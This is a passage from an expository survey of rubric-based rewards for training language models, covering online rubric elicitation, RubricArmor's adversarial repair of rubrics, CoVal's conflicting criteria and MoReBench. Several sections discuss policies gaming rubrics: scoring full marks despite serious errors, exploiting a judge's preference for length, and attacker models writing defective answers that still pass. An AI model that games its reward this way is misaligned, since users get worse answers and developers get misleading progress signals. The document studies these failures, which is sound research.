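A developer can wait for the policy to make mistakes instead of predicting them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training, using a language model, o3-mini, to write them from the differences between responses in eight pairwise comparisons.

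The paper tested this on a 7-billion-parameter policy with two sets of prompts, one general and one for experts. The policy did better than one trained on fixed human-written rubrics and one trained on a plain rating. The evaluation rubrics were fixed and contained none of the new criteria, so the policy couldn't score well just by meeting criteria written for it. But a fixed rubric has its own omissions, so the test shows that the extra criteria helped with the original goals but gives less evidence about whether they fixed faults that the original rubric ignored.

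*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a research agent, which searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with a retrieved source. A rubric written in advance can hardly cover everything such an agent might find or misreport. *MetaRubric* is more conservative: it revises criteria and reweights groups of criteria in response to the policy's errors, but keeps the requirements the initial rubric was meant to express.

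Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can cause feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator. Suppose the better answer in an early comparison happens to use headings, and the rubric gains a criterion for headings. Soon every answer has them, so the next comparison is between two heavily formatted answers and may well produce another criterion about formatting. Progress also becomes harder to measure. A reward of 0.6 at step 100 and one of 0.7 at step 400 come from different rubrics, so the increase doesn't show that the policy improved. To measure improvement, a developer needs a separate test that doesn't change.

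### Separating the best answers

Omissions do the most harm among high-scoring answers. Once two answers meet every criterion, the rubric gives them the same reward, even if one contains a serious error. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues derive how much mistakes at the top matter. Suppose that the starting model's answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the rubric's rewards have the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. The average true quality after training is then

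$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du \qquad \text{with } p(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer that receives reward $u$, $p(u)$ is how common that reward is after training, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, as before. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a perfect reward, the average is 0.81. If the reward ranks the worse half of answers in reverse order, it falls only to 0.79. If it ranks the better half in reverse, it falls to 0.63.

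This is why Zhang and colleagues write new criteria by comparing two strong answers. Besides the medical results, they report gains in finance, where the final rubrics raised the policy's score on PRBench, an expert-written benchmark, from 0.269 to 0.302. They also compared this training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates a strong model's answers. On HealthBench, fine-tuning scored 0.300, the same as reinforcement learning with rubrics written from the prompt alone, so in medicine the advantage over imitation came entirely from the revised criteria.

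The method finds only differences between two strong answers, so a fault that both share produces no criterion. It could also worsen the imbalance towards criteria that reward what an answer includes. In the vein-clot example, both new criteria reward an answer for mentioning something more.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, deliberately search for omissions. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written from the prompt. An attacking model then writes an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious defect. If it does, a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.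 The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

In one example, the question is about the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. It would presumably still accept a false claim about the population of Paris, since each repair fixes a defect that an attack has exposed.

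The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, in which one answer was known to be better. They also ran versions with part of the attack missing.

| How the rubric was written | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
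| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing a deliberately bad answer works better than speculating about faults, probably because the judge can check whether that answer passes. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. The gain varied with the model that wrote the rubrics, from 11.5 points on that group with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to 0.9 points with GLM-5.1, whose initial rubrics were already much better.

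The effect on training is smaller. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures, but it never led the next-best method by more than 1.6 points. The length-controlled results are the most relevant here because they adjust for a judge's preference for long answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RubricArmor raised the ordinary win rate by 11.9 points over the untrained policy, but the length-controlled rate by only 4.7. For *Chasing the Tail*, the figures were 12.3 and 3.0. Much of the apparent gain on this model came with longer answers, although more of RubricArmor's gain remained after the adjustment. On the smallest policy, length control made almost no difference to either method's gain.

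RubricArmor also depends on its quality judge to recognise defects that the rubric doesn't mention. If the judge marks down a harmless feature, the repaired rubric will penalise that feature throughout training. The attacking model may also produce faults that the policy never would, and miss the ones it would.

### An overall score beside the rubric

Nobody can list every fault, so a developer might keep an independent overall score alongside the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a score only for evaluation, but their figures suggest how it would work in a reward. On a 0-to-1 scale, the overall rating fell from 0.65 to 0.48 during medical training with the strong judge, while the share of the rubric that the policy met rose from 0.29 to 0.43. In a weighted mixture of the two, the overall rating would need about 45% of the weight for the untrained model to score higher than the trained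 one, so a small weight would have changed little.

Training on the overall score would also reward the policy for exploiting that judge's biases. The score is probably safer as a periodic check. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 came to prefer the untrained model on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, so running the check at each checkpoint would have given a warning that the rubric score did not. The check should use a different judge from the one in training, with instructions that have been tested against human preferences.

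### Conflicting criteria from different people

The omissions discussed so far are criteria that nearly everyone would want in the rubric, such as one against false claims. On contested questions, people disagree about what belongs there. Many of the public criteria that Hitzig and colleagues collected for CoVal directly conflict. On whether universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion calls for arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusions, while another calls for "a clear, one-sided stance". On average, participants rated the first positively and the second negatively, so a weighted sum rewards balance and penalises taking a side.

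Averaging doesn't settle every conflict. For a manager who asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone both had positive average ratings, so the full version rewards both. The four-criterion core version contains neither, although it does reward challenging the stereotype.

Some criteria in the core version still conflict. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Meeting both is hard. According to the published verdicts, two versions of GPT-5 did, although one of the printed answers leaves the family's belief as a blank for the parent to fill in.

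When Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal on new responses, its scores matched the group's ranking on about 75% of pairs. On the original responses, which participants had seen before they wrote their criteria, the full version matched on only 61% of pairs and the core on 58%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers caution that the two sets of responses differ too much for a direct comparison. They also found that a small difference in score predicted preferences only slightly better than chance, which matters for training because GRPO magnifies small differences.

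Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results for separate groups of people or under different weights, rather than a single ranking. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a way to infer such weights from an individual's choices. Let $x$ be the differences between two responses' ratings on each quality, $w$ the person's weights, and $y$ either 1 or −1 depending on which response the person prefers. Each choice then requires

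$$y\, w^\top x > 0$$

Suppose one response is a point more helpful and the other a point more accurate. Someone who prefers the first must give helpfulness more weight than accuracy. If the same person later prefers the more accurate response in another pair with the same differences, no set of weights fits both choices, so a weighted sum can't describe even this one person's preferences. The method can detect such cases.

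### Two rubrics for the same dilemma

Experts and models also write different rubrics for the same case. Zhu and Lazar (2026) examined this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* using *MoReBench*, whose rubrics for moral dilemmas come from professional philosophers. Leading models' answers meet only about 60% to 75% of these rubrics. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write rubrics, and had a judge check how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's version covered.

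On 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0%. Four small models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, although their own answers to the dilemmas scored below 60%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models recognise far more moral considerations than they mention in an answer. That may be right, but an 8-billion-parameter model covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests the measure is too lenient to separate strong rubrics from weak ones.

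They also counted criteria that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain the most unmatched material, and compared each philosopher's rubric with rubrics from 11 models. On average, a model's rubric had 5.2 criteria that the philosopher's lacked, and the philosopher's had 2.3 that the model's lacked, a ratio of 2.26.

| Subject of the criterion | Only in the philosophers' rubrics | Only in the models' rubrics |
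|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Responsibilities of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Limits of one's knowledge | 285 | 829 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |

Most of the models' extra criteria are about how to reason or present the reasoning, such as giving a balanced account or suggesting practical steps. The combined totals for the first three subjects are close, at 1,330 and 1,448. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration. A policy trained on the models' rubrics would therefore get more of its reward from balance and practical advice, while one trained on the philosophers' would get more from the moral details of the case.

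The philosophers' and models' criteria can lead to different verdicts even when they make the same point. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, and had a judge apply both criteria in each pair to the same answer. The answers met 81.4% of the philosophers' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. The verdicts differed in 17% of pairs, and in 9% of those with the most similar wording. The philosophers' versions often contained extra conditions, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane".

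*MoReBench*'s instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the original rubrics understated the models' ability at moral reasoning.

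But more general criteria are also easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Gemma and another small model each met about 83% of the rewritten positive criteria. If such a rubric were used as a reward, every rollout would often get the same verdict, and the policy would learn little from it. The original criteria distinguish more between answers, but sometimes they do so by penalising a reasonable argument for differing from the philosopher's. Choosing between the two versions means judging which differences in moral reasoning deserve a reward, and that can't be determined from either set of scores.
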